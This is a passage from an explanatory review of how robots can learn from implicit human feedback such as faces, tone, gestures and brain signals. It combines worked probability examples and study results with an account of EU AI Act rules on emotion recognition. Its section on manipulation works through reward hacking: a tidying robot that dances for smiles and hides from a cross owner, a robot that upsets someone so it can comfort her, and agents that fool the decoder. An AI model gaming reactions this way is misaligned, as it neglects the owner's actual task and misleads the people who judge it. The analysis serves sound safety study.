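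Knierim and colleagues multiplied each measure of the voice by 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", then correlated it with the advantage. For loudness and energy, the correlation was significant for three teachers, but it was negative for one of them. There was no significant correlation across the whole group. The positive correlations, 0.15 and 0.25, are hard to attribute to tone, because a teacher who said every word at the same volume could produce a positive correlation just by saying "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones.

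The researchers nevertheless added prosody to TAMER and trained it on recordings from four of the sessions. It learned to choose significantly more of the best actions for three of the four teachers, but the average improvement across all four was not significant.

A second experiment recorded one person saying "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games. In two of the games, the pitch of "no" was higher when the player was doing worse, with a correlation between pitch and reward of −0.77 in Seaquest and −0.38 in Space Invaders. The correlation in Ms. Pac-Man was −0.12 and not significant. Using the player's speech to help infer a reward function raised the trained agent's score in all three games, for example from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. But the method used both the words and their pitch, so the gain could have come from the words alone.

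### When words and tone disagree

In Candon's example, "good job robot" can be sincere praise or sarcasm. If a robot scores the words as +1 and the sarcastic tone as −1 and adds them, it gets 0 and learns nothing, even though the combination may be strong evidence of a bad action. Suppose someone says "great" in a flat voice after 12% of a robot's bad actions and 2% of its good ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, twice that of the frown in the earlier example. The robot can learn this only if it treats the word and tone together as one cue.

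The words can also be negative when the tone is warm. A fond "no, silly" might refer to a small mistake, or to a large one that the speaker found funny. Kismet's decoder, which ignored words, could have classified it as praise. When Kismet smiled at one woman's scolding, she could see that it had misunderstood, and she giggled and then scolded it more loudly. If a robot updated its reward estimate without showing any response, she would have no reason to correct it.

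The right interpretation also depends on the speaker. Roche (2015) suggests that cultural experience may strongly shape how people express and perceive emotion in speech. A flat voice could be sarcasm from one person and ordinary speech from another, so the robot would need data on how each person usually sounds.

### Speech models since 2025

Modern speech models can represent differences in tone that a transcript leaves out. *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback* (2025) compares recordings of the same feedback word spoken in different ways. Some existing models' representations correlated strongly with listeners' similarity judgments, and further training improved the representations. But two versions of "okay" can sound alike and still express different judgments of a robot.

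A model may also detect a difference in tone but fail to act on it. *Hear2Act* (2026) is a benchmark of 480 scenarios for voice assistants. Each scenario has two versions, one that conveys the relevant information through the user's words and one that conveys it through tone. The benchmark separately tests whether a model can detect the difference in the recordings. The voices are synthetic and may be easier or harder to interpret than a real person talking to a robot.

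Robots are also beginning to use sound directly. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that takes spoken instructions without first converting them to text. It compresses 1,500 short frames of speech into 32 tokens, the units the model processes. Tone could survive this compression, but training a model only to follow instructions does little to preserve it.

In one task from *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the same word can mean that the robot should keep an object or switch to another, depending on the tone. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements and carry it out before processing new input, so they can miss a brief sound that begins and ends in between. To address this, the paper's system, HEAR, keeps a running memory of audio. HEAR succeeded in 81% of trials on the paper's simulated benchmark,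 but that average includes tasks with beeps, clicks and other sounds, so it doesn't measure how well HEAR interprets tone.

HEAR uses tone to decide what to do next, not to score past actions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) is closer to reward learning. It uses a large language model and multimodal cues to divide a person's overall feedback on a conversation into rewards for its parts. The method is for dialogue agents, though, and a robot would also have to match each cue to a physical action.

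### Nods, shrugs and helping hands

Some gestures have a conventional meaning. A thumbs up, a head shake or a shrug is close to explicit feedback when the person directs it at the robot. People usually make other movements, such as leaning in or reaching out, without intending to communicate.

Even conventional gestures can be ambiguous. In conversation, a nod can mean "I'm listening" or "I understand", as it often did when Oppenheim's learners responded to their instructors. A nod while a robot is explaining its plan is weaker evidence of approval than a nod just after it puts a cup on a shelf. Nods from viewers of Cui and colleagues' driving game were associated with gains, perhaps because nobody was talking to the viewers.

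A shrug can be informative even though it is neither positive nor negative. If a robot asks which of two shelves a cup should go on and its owner shrugs, she may have no preference, in which case both shelves should get about the same reward. Or she may not know, in which case the robot has learned nothing about the shelves.

Unprompted movements vary just as much in what they reveal. In *Understanding the Embodied Teacher*, Berlin used teachers' natural nonverbal cues to direct a robot's attention to the relevant parts of a task. These cues help the robot learn, but they aren't judgments of its performance. A customer helping the coffee robot by hand was a far clearer sign of an error than a customer leaning in.

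A customer who puts in the missing capsule is trying to get a coffee, not to teach the robot. But her action shows both that something went wrong and what the robot should have done, while a frown or an annoyed "no" shows only that something went wrong.

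## Combining social cues with explicit feedback and task reward

In Candon's example, someone making a pizza with a robot wants the pepperoni under the cheese, but the robot passes her the cheese first. Candon thinks she might not consider the mistake bad enough to press a "bad job" button, but might roll her eyes and put the cheese aside. A robot that learns only from buttons would miss her objection. Reactions like the eye roll can be misread, so using both should help, particularly if the two signals tend to mislead the robot at different times.

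### Comparing a rare signal with a noisy one

Information theory offers a way to compare a button that people rarely press with a face that a decoder often misreads. One bit is the information in a completely reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a signal is right with probability a and arrives on a fraction q of the robot's steps, the average information per step is:

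I = q × [1 − H(a)], where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H(a) is the uncertainty that remains after the signal arrives. It is 1 for a signal no more accurate than a coin toss and 0 for one that is never wrong. The formula assumes that good and bad actions are equally common, that the signal is wrong equally often for both, and that whether a signal arrives does not depend on whether the action was good.

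A person might press a feedback button on 5% of steps, with the button right 90% of the time, while a face decoder might find an expression to read on 60% of steps and be right 66% of the time. The 66% is the decoder's accuracy for the control group in Li and colleagues' museum study, and the other three figures are invented.

| Signal | Share of steps | Bits per reading | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
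| Button, 90% accurate | 5% | 0.53 | 0.027 |
| Face, 66% accurate | 60% | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| Face, with rarer expressions | 20% | 0.075 | 0.015 |

Each key press gives about as much information as seven face readings, but there are twelve times as many face readings as presses, so the face gives more information overall. Key presses give more if the decoder finds an expression on fewer than about 35% of steps. Li and colleagues tested their decoder only around key presses, and it would probably be less accurate at other times.

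Correlated errors can also reverse the comparison between the face and the button. Suppose the robot keeps repeating the same kind of action, each expression lasts three steps, and the decoder reads it the same way each time. Only 20 of the 60 readings in 100 steps are new, so the face provides about 0.015 bits per step, less than the button. If the decoder consistently misreads a particular person, more readings of her face won't correct the mistake.

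If only one action in ten is bad, the robot starts with less uncertainty, so both signals provide less information. The button gives about 0.011 bits per step and the face about 0.016.

An average over many steps doesn't show which signal to believe when they conflict. A "good job" press multiplies by 9 the odds that the action was good, while one negative face reading multiplies by about 1.9 the odds that it was bad. Outweighing the press would take four independent negative readings.

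### Multiplying the likelihoods

If the robot knows how often each signal follows good and bad actions, it can combine them with Bayes' rule. For a reward r, a facial cue f and a button press b:

P(r | f, b) ∝ P(f | r) × P(b | r) × P(r)

Suppose 10% of the robot's actions are bad, so the odds of a bad action are 1:9. A "bad job" press with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A frown with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises them to 3:1, or 75%.

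Candon and colleagues' pizza-making study multiplies likelihoods in the same way, but its implicit feedback is what people do with the ingredients, not a facial or vocal cue. The robot passes ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know what order the person prefers or how many ingredients she wants on the shared table at once. Eight weights, w, describe these preferences and apply to both the robot's actions and the person's.

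The program converts every piece of feedback into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones. A "good job" press accepts what the robot did and rejects everything else it could have done. A "bad job" press does the reverse. When the person adds an ingredient, the program accepts her action and rejects her alternatives. The probability of a piece of feedback is then:

P(feedback | w) = Σ exp(β × R(a)) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β × R(a)) over all available actions

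Here R(a) is the reward of action a if the preference weights are w, and β measures how consistently the person follows her preferences. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the feedback so far and searches for the weights that maximize the product.

For example, suppose the robot is trying to work out whether a person wants pepperoni first or cheese first. The preferred ingredient is worth 2 points, anything else is worth 0, and β is 1. The robot passes the cheese when it could have passed pepperoni or sauce, and the person presses "bad job". The probability of that press is 0.89 if she wants pepperoni first and 0.21 if she wants cheese first. Later she has both within reach and adds the pepperoni. The probability of that choice is 0.88 if she wants pepperoni first and 0.12 if she wants cheese first. If the robot initially considered the two preferences equally likely, it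 is now 97% sure that she wants pepperoni first.

The robot's confidence depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.1, the robot would treat her choices as nearly random, and the same two events would raise its belief only to 58%.

In simulation, the robot estimated the weights more accurately from button feedback and the person's actions together than from either alone. After ten pizzas, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.15 with both, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. However, the simulated person gave correct button feedback at every step, and her actions followed the same mathematical model that the robot used to interpret them. The estimates were worse when the robot's assumption about how consistently she acted was wrong.

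The researchers then had 21 people each make three pizzas with a real robot arm. They analysed the recordings afterwards, so the robot didn't adapt during the session. They also used a practice pizza to fit β separately for each person's actions and button presses.

| Feedback | Error in estimated weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.005 | 47% |
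| Task actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The type of feedback did not have a statistically significant effect on the error (p = 0.07). Adding buttons to task actions made the estimated weights slightly more accurate but slightly increased the conflicts. Either difference could be due to chance, and Candon and colleagues advise caution. The clearest pattern is that buttons alone did worst, as you would expect if people busy with the pizza task don't press them often.

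### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Suppose a person misreads a label and thinks the robot has picked up the wrong jar. She presses "bad job" and frowns, both because of the same mistake, so the two signals are not independent.

If she frowns at every "bad job" press, whether or not she is right, the frown adds no information beyond the press. The probability that the action was bad should stay at 50%, but a robot that treats the signals as independent will raise it to 75%. After two such presses about the same kind of action, the robot will estimate its chance of being wrong at about 1% when the real chance is 10%. It may then stop asking questions or give less weight to a later press that contradicts its estimate.

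The correct formula replaces P(f | r) with P(f | b, r), the probability of the frown given both the reward and the press. To use it, the robot has to learn how often the person frowns with and without a press, which takes more data. A fix that needs less data is to ignore the face whenever the person presses a button. If she presses on 5% of steps, the robot loses few facial cues, though it should also ignore an expression that continues after the press.

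Two cues can overlap in the same way. A sigh changes both the face and the voice, so separate decoders for each may count it twice. Signals can also be more informative together than apart, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice, and multiplying separate likelihoods would miss this.

### Adding faces to survey answers

A classifier that receives both signals can learn from examples how they overlap. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, using the online version of their Space Invaders game. Each of the 194 people in the final dataset played twice alongside a program-controlled ship. In one game, the ship came over to help twice while enemies remained on its own side. In the other, it came only after it had destroyed them all.

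The researchers didn't tell people to cooperate, compete or make expressions. After each game, participants rated the experience and the co-player, including how annoying and competent it was and whether they liked its behaviour. At the end, 60% said they preferred late help, 26% preferred early help and 14% had no preference.

OpenFace 2.0 measured gaze, head movement and action units from the webcam videos, which the researchers reduced to 59 summary numbers per game. They then trained four standard kinds of classifier to predict each person's preference, always testing on someone outside the training data. These are the best F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers:

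| Classifier | Survey | Survey and nonverbal signals | Best with personal or game information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Guessing each answer in proportion to its frequency scored 0.33. Nonverbal signals improved three of the four classifiers by 0.03 to 0.06, even though the survey had already asked people whether they liked each behaviour. Adding information about the game or the player helped further, which fits Candon's example of the player who looked upset because she had lost a life.

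The gain from nonverbal signals may be smaller than it looks. Candon and colleagues report the best score for each combination of inputs, and they describe four versions of the survey features and twenty of the nonverbal ones. If they tried every pairing, the combined score is the best of 80 attempts, while the survey score is the best of four. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The researchers did not report a significance test for the difference between the two scores.

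In a random forest that used every kind of information, the most important features were how much the person liked the co-player's behaviour and how annoying and competent it seemed. Two combinations of nonverbal features came next. Together they mainly reflected blinking in the game with late help, and raised outer brows, downturned lip corners and stretched lips in the game with early help. OpenFace 2.0 measures the two mouth movements poorly, so a better face tracker might find more information in them.

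The classifiers also solved an easier problem than a robot faces when learning during a task. They summarised reactions over whole games and chose between two behaviours, so they didn't have to match an expression to an action. None of the combinations that Candon and colleagues compared used nonverbal signals alone.

### Button presses as labels for the face

A robot can also use each button press to learn what the person's face looks like when she approves or disapproves. It saves the few seconds of video around the press, labels them as approval or disapproval depending on the button, and uses them to update its decoder. When she doesn't press anything, it uses the decoder to infer her feedback from her face.

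A simple decoder might store q, the rate at which the person frowns after bad actions. At each "bad job" press, it sets f to 1 if she frowned and 0 if she didn't, and updates the rate:

q ← q + η × (f − q)

The learning rate η determines how quickly old evidence loses weight. Suppose a teacher used to frown after 30% of bad actions but has stopped reacting. With η at 0.1, the estimated frown rate takes ten "bad job" presses to fall to about 10%. If the teacher presses a button on 5% of steps and half of those presses are negative, that takes about 400 steps. With η at 0.3, it takes three presses, or about 120 steps, but a single frown would raise the estimate from 30% to 51%.

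The robot also needs the rate of frowns at "good job" presses to calculate a likelihood ratio. Mistaken presses distort both rates. If one press in ten is wrong, true frown rates of 30% and 10% appear as 28% and 12%, and the ratio drops from 3 to about 2.3. This makes the decoder too cautious, which is safer than the overconfidence caused by counting evidence twice.

Veeriah and colleagues tested a version of this idea called face valuing, in which an agent learned from button presses which of one user's facial expressions predicted more presses. They point out that face valuing has an advantage over TAMER when people change their minds. A TAMER agent learns to predict feedback for particular actions, so the trainer has to give more feedback to change those predictions. A face-valuing agent learns what the user's expressions mean, and those meanings can stay the same when the user starts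 to prefer a different grip.

The main weakness is that button presses are not a random sample of the person's opinions. In the pizza example, she presses "bad job" for serious mistakes but not for cheese that arrives too early, so the decoder may learn what she looks like when she is angry but never receive a label for the eye roll. REACT pairs people's reactions with their button presses, so researchers could use it to check for this problem, at least in the two kinds of interaction it covers.

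### Letting a reaction prompt a question

Facial cues are ambiguous, so a robot might do better to ask about a frown than to learn from it directly. Candon (2023), in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*, proposed using implicit feedback to prompt requests for explicit feedback. Stiber's robot already asks a question when it detects a reaction, so that it can correct errors during a task.

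Whether a question is worthwhile depends on its cost. Suppose that leaving a mistake uncorrected costs 10 points, correcting something that was fine costs 4, and a question costs 1 and always gets a true answer. If p is the probability that the latest action was bad, the robot should ask when:

1 < 10p and 1 < 4(1 − p)

The robot should therefore ask when p is between 10% and 75%, carry on when p is lower, and correct the action without asking when p is higher.

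If 5% of the robot's actions are bad, it normally has no reason to ask about one. If the person frowns after 30% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, a frown has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the action was bad to about 14%, which justifies a question. The robot will then ask about 11 times in 100 actions and find one or two of its five mistakes. If asking a question loses the robot 2 points, a single frown no longer justifies it.

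If the robot misreads a frown, it then takes a moment of the person's attention but doesn't learn the wrong reward. But the robot never asks about mistakes that she didn't notice or react to. If it estimated its error rate from her answers, it would get 14% when the true rate is 5%. And if it used her answers to train a face decoder, it would have no examples of mistakes without frowns. A few questions at random moments would help with both problems.

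So far, experiments on when to ask for feedback have timed the requests around the robot's behaviour. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues had a robot remind people to give feedback during Space Invaders. People gave feedback sooner and more often when the reminder came before a change in the robot's behaviour. Candon told AIhub that people didn't give more feedback when the robot asked for it "so we can be a better team" than when it asked "so I can be a better teammate", but the first wording made them feel that their feedback was more helpful. She suggests that another good time to ask is when a person reacts.

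She also plans to study whether implicit feedback can qualify explicit feedback. For example, a person who grimaces while pressing "good job" might mean that the action was acceptable but not what they wanted.

### Reactions before a physical correction

A person who pushes a robot's arm onto a new path shows it what to do instead, but not always why. Suppose a robot carries a full cup over a laptop and then past a lamp, and its owner pushes the arm away from both. The push alone doesn't show which object worried her. If she winced while the cup was over the laptop, the wince is evidence that the laptop worried her, and it also shows that the problem began before the push.

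No study appears to have tested whether facial or vocal reactions help a robot learn from physical corrections. The closest evidence comes from the coffee robot in the university hallway, whose customers often reacted to an error and then fixed it by hand. Stiber, Khan and colleagues recorded both responses, but their robot didn't learn from either. Candon and colleagues mention that researchers could add corrections to their pizza method.

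The two signals would often not be independent, because someone about to push a robot arm may grimace from effort or concentration. A learner that multiplied the signals' likelihoods would again need an estimate of how often people grimace while pushing, whatever they think of the robot.

### Filling the gaps in a task reward

Sometimes the robot has a reward function but rarely receives any reward. A robot arm that gets points only for putting a can in the right place may fail for hours without learning which movements were better than others. Decoded feedback can supply reward in the meantime, even if it is often wrong.

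*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, from Korea University, tests this with brain signals. They aren't social cues, but they illustrate how a noisy implicit signal can supplement a task reward. Electrodes on the scalp pick up error-related potentials, which occur when someone notices a mistake. A decoder estimates the probability of an error response, p, and the arm's reward becomes:

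r = r_task + w × (1 − p)

If the decoder gives an average p of 0.6 after bad movements and 0.4 after good ones, and the weight w is 0.7, a bad movement receives 0.28 and a good one 0.42. The difference is small, but the task reward alone would be 0 for both until the arm succeeded or hit something.

The simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward gave points for success and took them away for collisions, and the dense reward added points for following a good path. The third combined the sparse reward with decoded brain signals. These are the average success rates in each third of training:

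| Reward | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse with brain signals | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Brain signals clearly improved results over the sparse reward. The researchers call the result comparable to the dense reward, which overstates it given the 15-point gap at the end, though results varied widely. The arm also improved with signals from people whose brain responses were hard to decode. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people.

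Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the researchers replayed brain recordings from an earlier experiment in which people had watched a different robot make errors. A program presumably had to select which of the arm's movements would have provoked an error response. The experiment therefore shows that the learning algorithm can tolerate noise in real brain recordings, but not that the arm learned what any of the 12 people wanted it to do.

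The formula also gives the arm a positive reward for every step that doesn't look like an error, including steps when it does nothing. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the arm presumably couldn't get more reward by delaying. In a task that ended on success, it could get more by hovering near the target for as long as the person stayed calm. Using −p as the extra reward would remove that incentive, but it could make the arm end the task early to avoid further penalties.

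The researchers tried three weights, and the largest, 0.7, produced the best results. A large weight may not work best for faces, since too much weight on smiles can make a robot abandon its task to amuse people. The researchers suggest starting with a low weight and raising it during training. Arakawa and colleagues' DQN-TAMER instead gradually reduced the trainer's influence.

The better schedule depends on what the task reward leaves out. If the reward covers everything the person cares about, her reactions are useful mainly at the start, and the robot can rely on them less as it improves. But suppose she wants the arm to stay well clear of the cereal box, and the task reward penalises only collisions. If the robot stops using her reactions, it will eventually learn to take the shorter path close to the box.

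## Manipulation, consent and legal limits

A robot that counts people's reactions as reward can increase that reward without doing its task any better, for example by being funny or by avoiding someone in a bad mood. The robot doesn't have to plan this or understand people, because trial and error reinforces whatever brings more smiles and fewer frowns.

### Jokes, hiding and unfinished work

Suppose a robot tidies a house for ten hours, and its owner is cheerful for five hours and cross for five. The robot gains 1 point each time she smiles and loses 1 each time she frowns. If it tidies all day, it puts away 10 objects an hour. She smiles three times and frowns once in each cheerful hour, and frowns four times in each cross hour, mostly about other things.

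The robot could instead dance for her when she is cheerful and stay in another room, doing nothing, when she is cross. Dancing leaves time for only four objects an hour, but she smiles eight times an hour and still frowns once.

| Policy | Objects put away | Smiles | Frowns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy all day | 100 | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Dance or hide | 20 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

By dancing and hiding, the robot earns 45 more points for a fifth of the work, with 20 of those points coming from hiding and 25 from dancing. The owner may take a while to notice the hiding, since the robot is pleasant whenever she sees it. If the designer counted only smiles, the robot would gain nothing by hiding, but it would still dance and would learn nothing from frowns.

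Rewarding a robot for improvements in a person's mood, as Leite and colleagues did with their chess robot, gives it a reason to approach someone who is cross. But a robot rewarded only for how much its comforting improves someone's mood could increase its reward by annoying her first and then cheering her up. The chess robot had little opportunity to do this because its learning algorithm chose only its empathic responses.

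Of the experiments described so far, the Spanish tutor comes closest to a real case, because it raised the valence it was rewarded for. But its algorithm controlled only its emotional responses, so the experiment couldn't show whether a robot would neglect teaching to keep children happy.

Seeking smiles can also help. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier agent, built by Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, that predicted how likely people were to smile during a task and favoured behaviour that made smiling more likely, which improved its exploration. The incentive does harm when the robot can get smiles more easily by doing something other than the task.

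### Reactions as evidence about a fixed goal

In Cui and colleagues' formulation, the robot tries to maximise the person's hidden reward function and treats her reactions only as evidence about it. If the tidying robot is sure that its owner wants objects put away, it values tidying at 10 points an hour, dancing at 4 and hiding at 0, however much she smiles. A smile at the dance changes the robot's belief only if it is more likely under one reward function than under another.

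This robot also has no reason to avoid frowns. Suppose it is 50% sure that its latest action was bad, and its owner frowns after 30% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. It expects a frown 20% of the time, which would raise its belief to 75%. The other 80% of the time, a calm face would lower its belief to about 44%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is:

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.5

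On average, looking at her face doesn't change the robot's estimate of how well it is working, so hiding from her wouldn't raise that estimate and would only leave the robot less informed. By contrast, a robot that scores each frown as −1 has an expected loss of 0.2 points whenever she watches it act.

That calculation assumes that the robot has the right frown and smile rates. Suppose it initially puts the chance that its owner wants it to dance at 1%, and assumes that she smiles after 30% of the actions she wants and 10% of those she doesn't. But she finds the dances funny and smiles at 80% of them. After ten dances and eight smiles, the robot will be about 98% sure that she wants it to dance. Cui and colleagues' decoder can make this mistake because it can't learn from a face alone that dances are funny.

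The robot also has to include the correct reward function among those it considers. If the driving agent's list of six had left it out, more reactions could have made the agent confident in a wrong one.

A robot might also mistake a calm face for approval when its owner has only stopped expecting better. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't model changing expectations.

Their framework also lets a robot improve its policy directly from decoded reactions, without first inferring a reward function. If the designer uses the decoder's output as reward, the original incentive returns, and the robot will learn to do whatever raises that output, including things that make the decoder misread a face.

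### People who steer the robot

Someone who knows that a robot reads faces can deliberately perform expressions to influence what it learns. This is mostly harmless in the person's own home, since performing expressions is one way to teach a robot. It matters more when what the robot learns affects other people. Cui and colleagues call this risk "adversarial reactions" and give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move through busy walkways without disrupting anyone.

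Suppose such a robot meets people 200 times a day in one corridor. Ninety people meet it twice each and frown at 10% of those meetings, or 18 times. Another person wants the robot out of the corridor, so she frowns all 20 times she meets it. She produces more than half of the frowns and raises the overall rate from 10% to 19%. The robot might then move to another corridor, where it could be a greater nuisance.

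If the robot works out a frown rate for each person and then averages the 91 rates, the result is only 11%. But to do this it has to recognise people, which means storing data about their faces. The correction would also reduce the influence of someone with a good reason to frown, such as a patient on crutches who keeps having to step aside. The robot can't tell whether a frown is justified, whereas a member of staff could look into a spoken complaint.

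Biased training data can also unintentionally give some people more influence than others. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may produce unexpected behaviour with people its training data represents poorly. If the decoder detects most of one group's frowns but only half of another's, the hospital robot will keep out of the first group's way more carefully.

Cui and colleagues also caution against treating a decoder's output as a description of someone's character. A worker whose face the decoder often scores as negative isn't necessarily a negative person.

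### Consent to an involuntary signal

People press a feedback button to tell the robot something, but they wince without deciding to. A person can agree in advance to let a robot read her face, yet she can't decide whether to share each expression as it happens. To withhold one, she would have to control her face, cover the camera or leave the room.

Her agreement therefore must specify how the robot may use her reactions. Cui and colleagues are concerned about systems that record people's reactions to advertisements, political messages or online content without consent. A company could use such recordings to infer people's views on sensitive topics or to make its messages more persuasive. A home robot could collect the same information by accident if its camera is running while its owner watches the news. One safeguard would be to interpret facial expressions only in the few seconds after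 the robot acts, and then delete the video.

Fully explaining to people how a robot learns from their reactions may change those reactions. Some people may exaggerate their expressions and others may hide them. In Cui and colleagues' study, participants consented to the recording and the researchers debriefed them at the end, but a manufacturer can't wait until afterwards to explain what its robot does.

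Visitors and children also complicate consent, because the owner can't consent for every adult who walks past the camera. The robot could decode only the owner's face, but it would still have to compare each visitor's face with hers to determine whom to ignore. It would also ignore a guest's grimace if it ran over her foot. A visible camera light, an off switch and a spoken "stop" would give visitors some control without the robot having to read their faces.

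### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), biometric data includes facial expressions, gestures, voice, eye movements and brain signals. The data doesn't have to be able to identify someone, unlike biometric data under EU data protection law. Written text isn't biometric data, so software that infers mood from typed comments alone falls outside the definition.

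Three sets of rules apply to these systems, from different dates:

| Rule | Where it applies | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to the system | Professional uses, with an exception for law enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | Emotion recognition systems outside the ban | 2 December 2027 |

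The high-risk requirements, which include risk management and human oversight, were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The practices it added to the banned list concern sexual images, not emotion recognition. The duty to inform people kept its original date, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

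Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Lawmakers' two main reasons for the ban were that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring and that the science is doubtful. The Act lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion recognition. These correspond to three of the criteria in the review by Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission cites.

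The European Commission counts warehouses, shops and temporary work sites as workplaces under the ban, and says it also covers trainees and volunteers. A factory robot that learned from signs of frustration in the worker beside it would probably be illegal. The Spanish tutor would probably be illegal too if a European preschool used it, because the Commission lists inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use.

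Customers have less protection than employees. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not to track anger in its employees.

The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. Any use must be strictly necessary, and the employer can't use the data for anything else. A robot arm might therefore be allowed to stop when a worker looks frightened, if no less intrusive method would protect her, but it couldn't also use her fear as a reward signal.

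Care robots fall outside the ban, even though nurses will often be in view. The organisation using the robot has to take steps to keep it from interpreting the social cues of staff, and make sure that staff don't suffer for anything the robot does infer about them.

### Telling people that a robot reads their faces

Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A café with an emotion-reading robot is a deployer and has to inform its customers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require clear information by the time of first exposure, so a notice beside the till would be too late if the robot had already been watching customers in the queue.

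Someone who uses the same robot at home for private purposes isn't a deployer, so this rule doesn't require her to tell her guests. The rule requires deployers to inform people, not to get their consent. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that a notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use legal. Data protection law also still applies.

### Is a reward decoder an emotion recognition system?

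Cui and colleagues' decoder outputs rewards, not emotion labels such as "angry" or "pleased", and the EU's AI Act doesn't mention reward decoders. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system is ambiguous, as the law firm Bird & Bird discusses in *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

On a narrow reading, the Act doesn't cover the decoder, because the decoder's purpose is to score the robot's action, not to determine how someone feels. The Act excludes the detection of obvious expressions unless they are used to infer emotions. The European Commission accepts that a broadcaster can count how often its presenters smile. A decoder that converts a frown directly into a reward arguably doesn't infer an emotion either, since a puzzled scowl and an angry one could both produce −1.

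On a broad reading, the Act covers the decoder because it estimates whether someone is satisfied. The Act lists satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions, and the definition also includes intentions. The Commission wants "emotions" interpreted widely and warns companies against avoiding the ban by calling emotions "attitudes". Replacing the label "dissatisfied" with "−1" looks like a similar way to avoid the ban. EUobserver warns that the Act's inconsistent use of "detect", "identify" and "infer" could help companies claim that the rules don't apply to them.

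The broad reading fits the purpose of the ban better. An employer with a record of every worker's decoded reactions could see who disliked a new procedure, whether the numbers were labelled "reward" or "anger". The best version of Cui and colleagues' decoder also learned to predict whether a gesture looked positive, negative or neutral, so it is harder to argue that the decoder ignores feelings.

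There is a stronger case that a robot falls outside the definition if it detects only a customer's hand reaching in to add a missing cup. It can treat the movement as a sign of an error without estimating whether the customer is annoyed.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Meanwhile, a company that wants a robot to learn from its workers could probably avoid the problem by asking for button presses or written comments.
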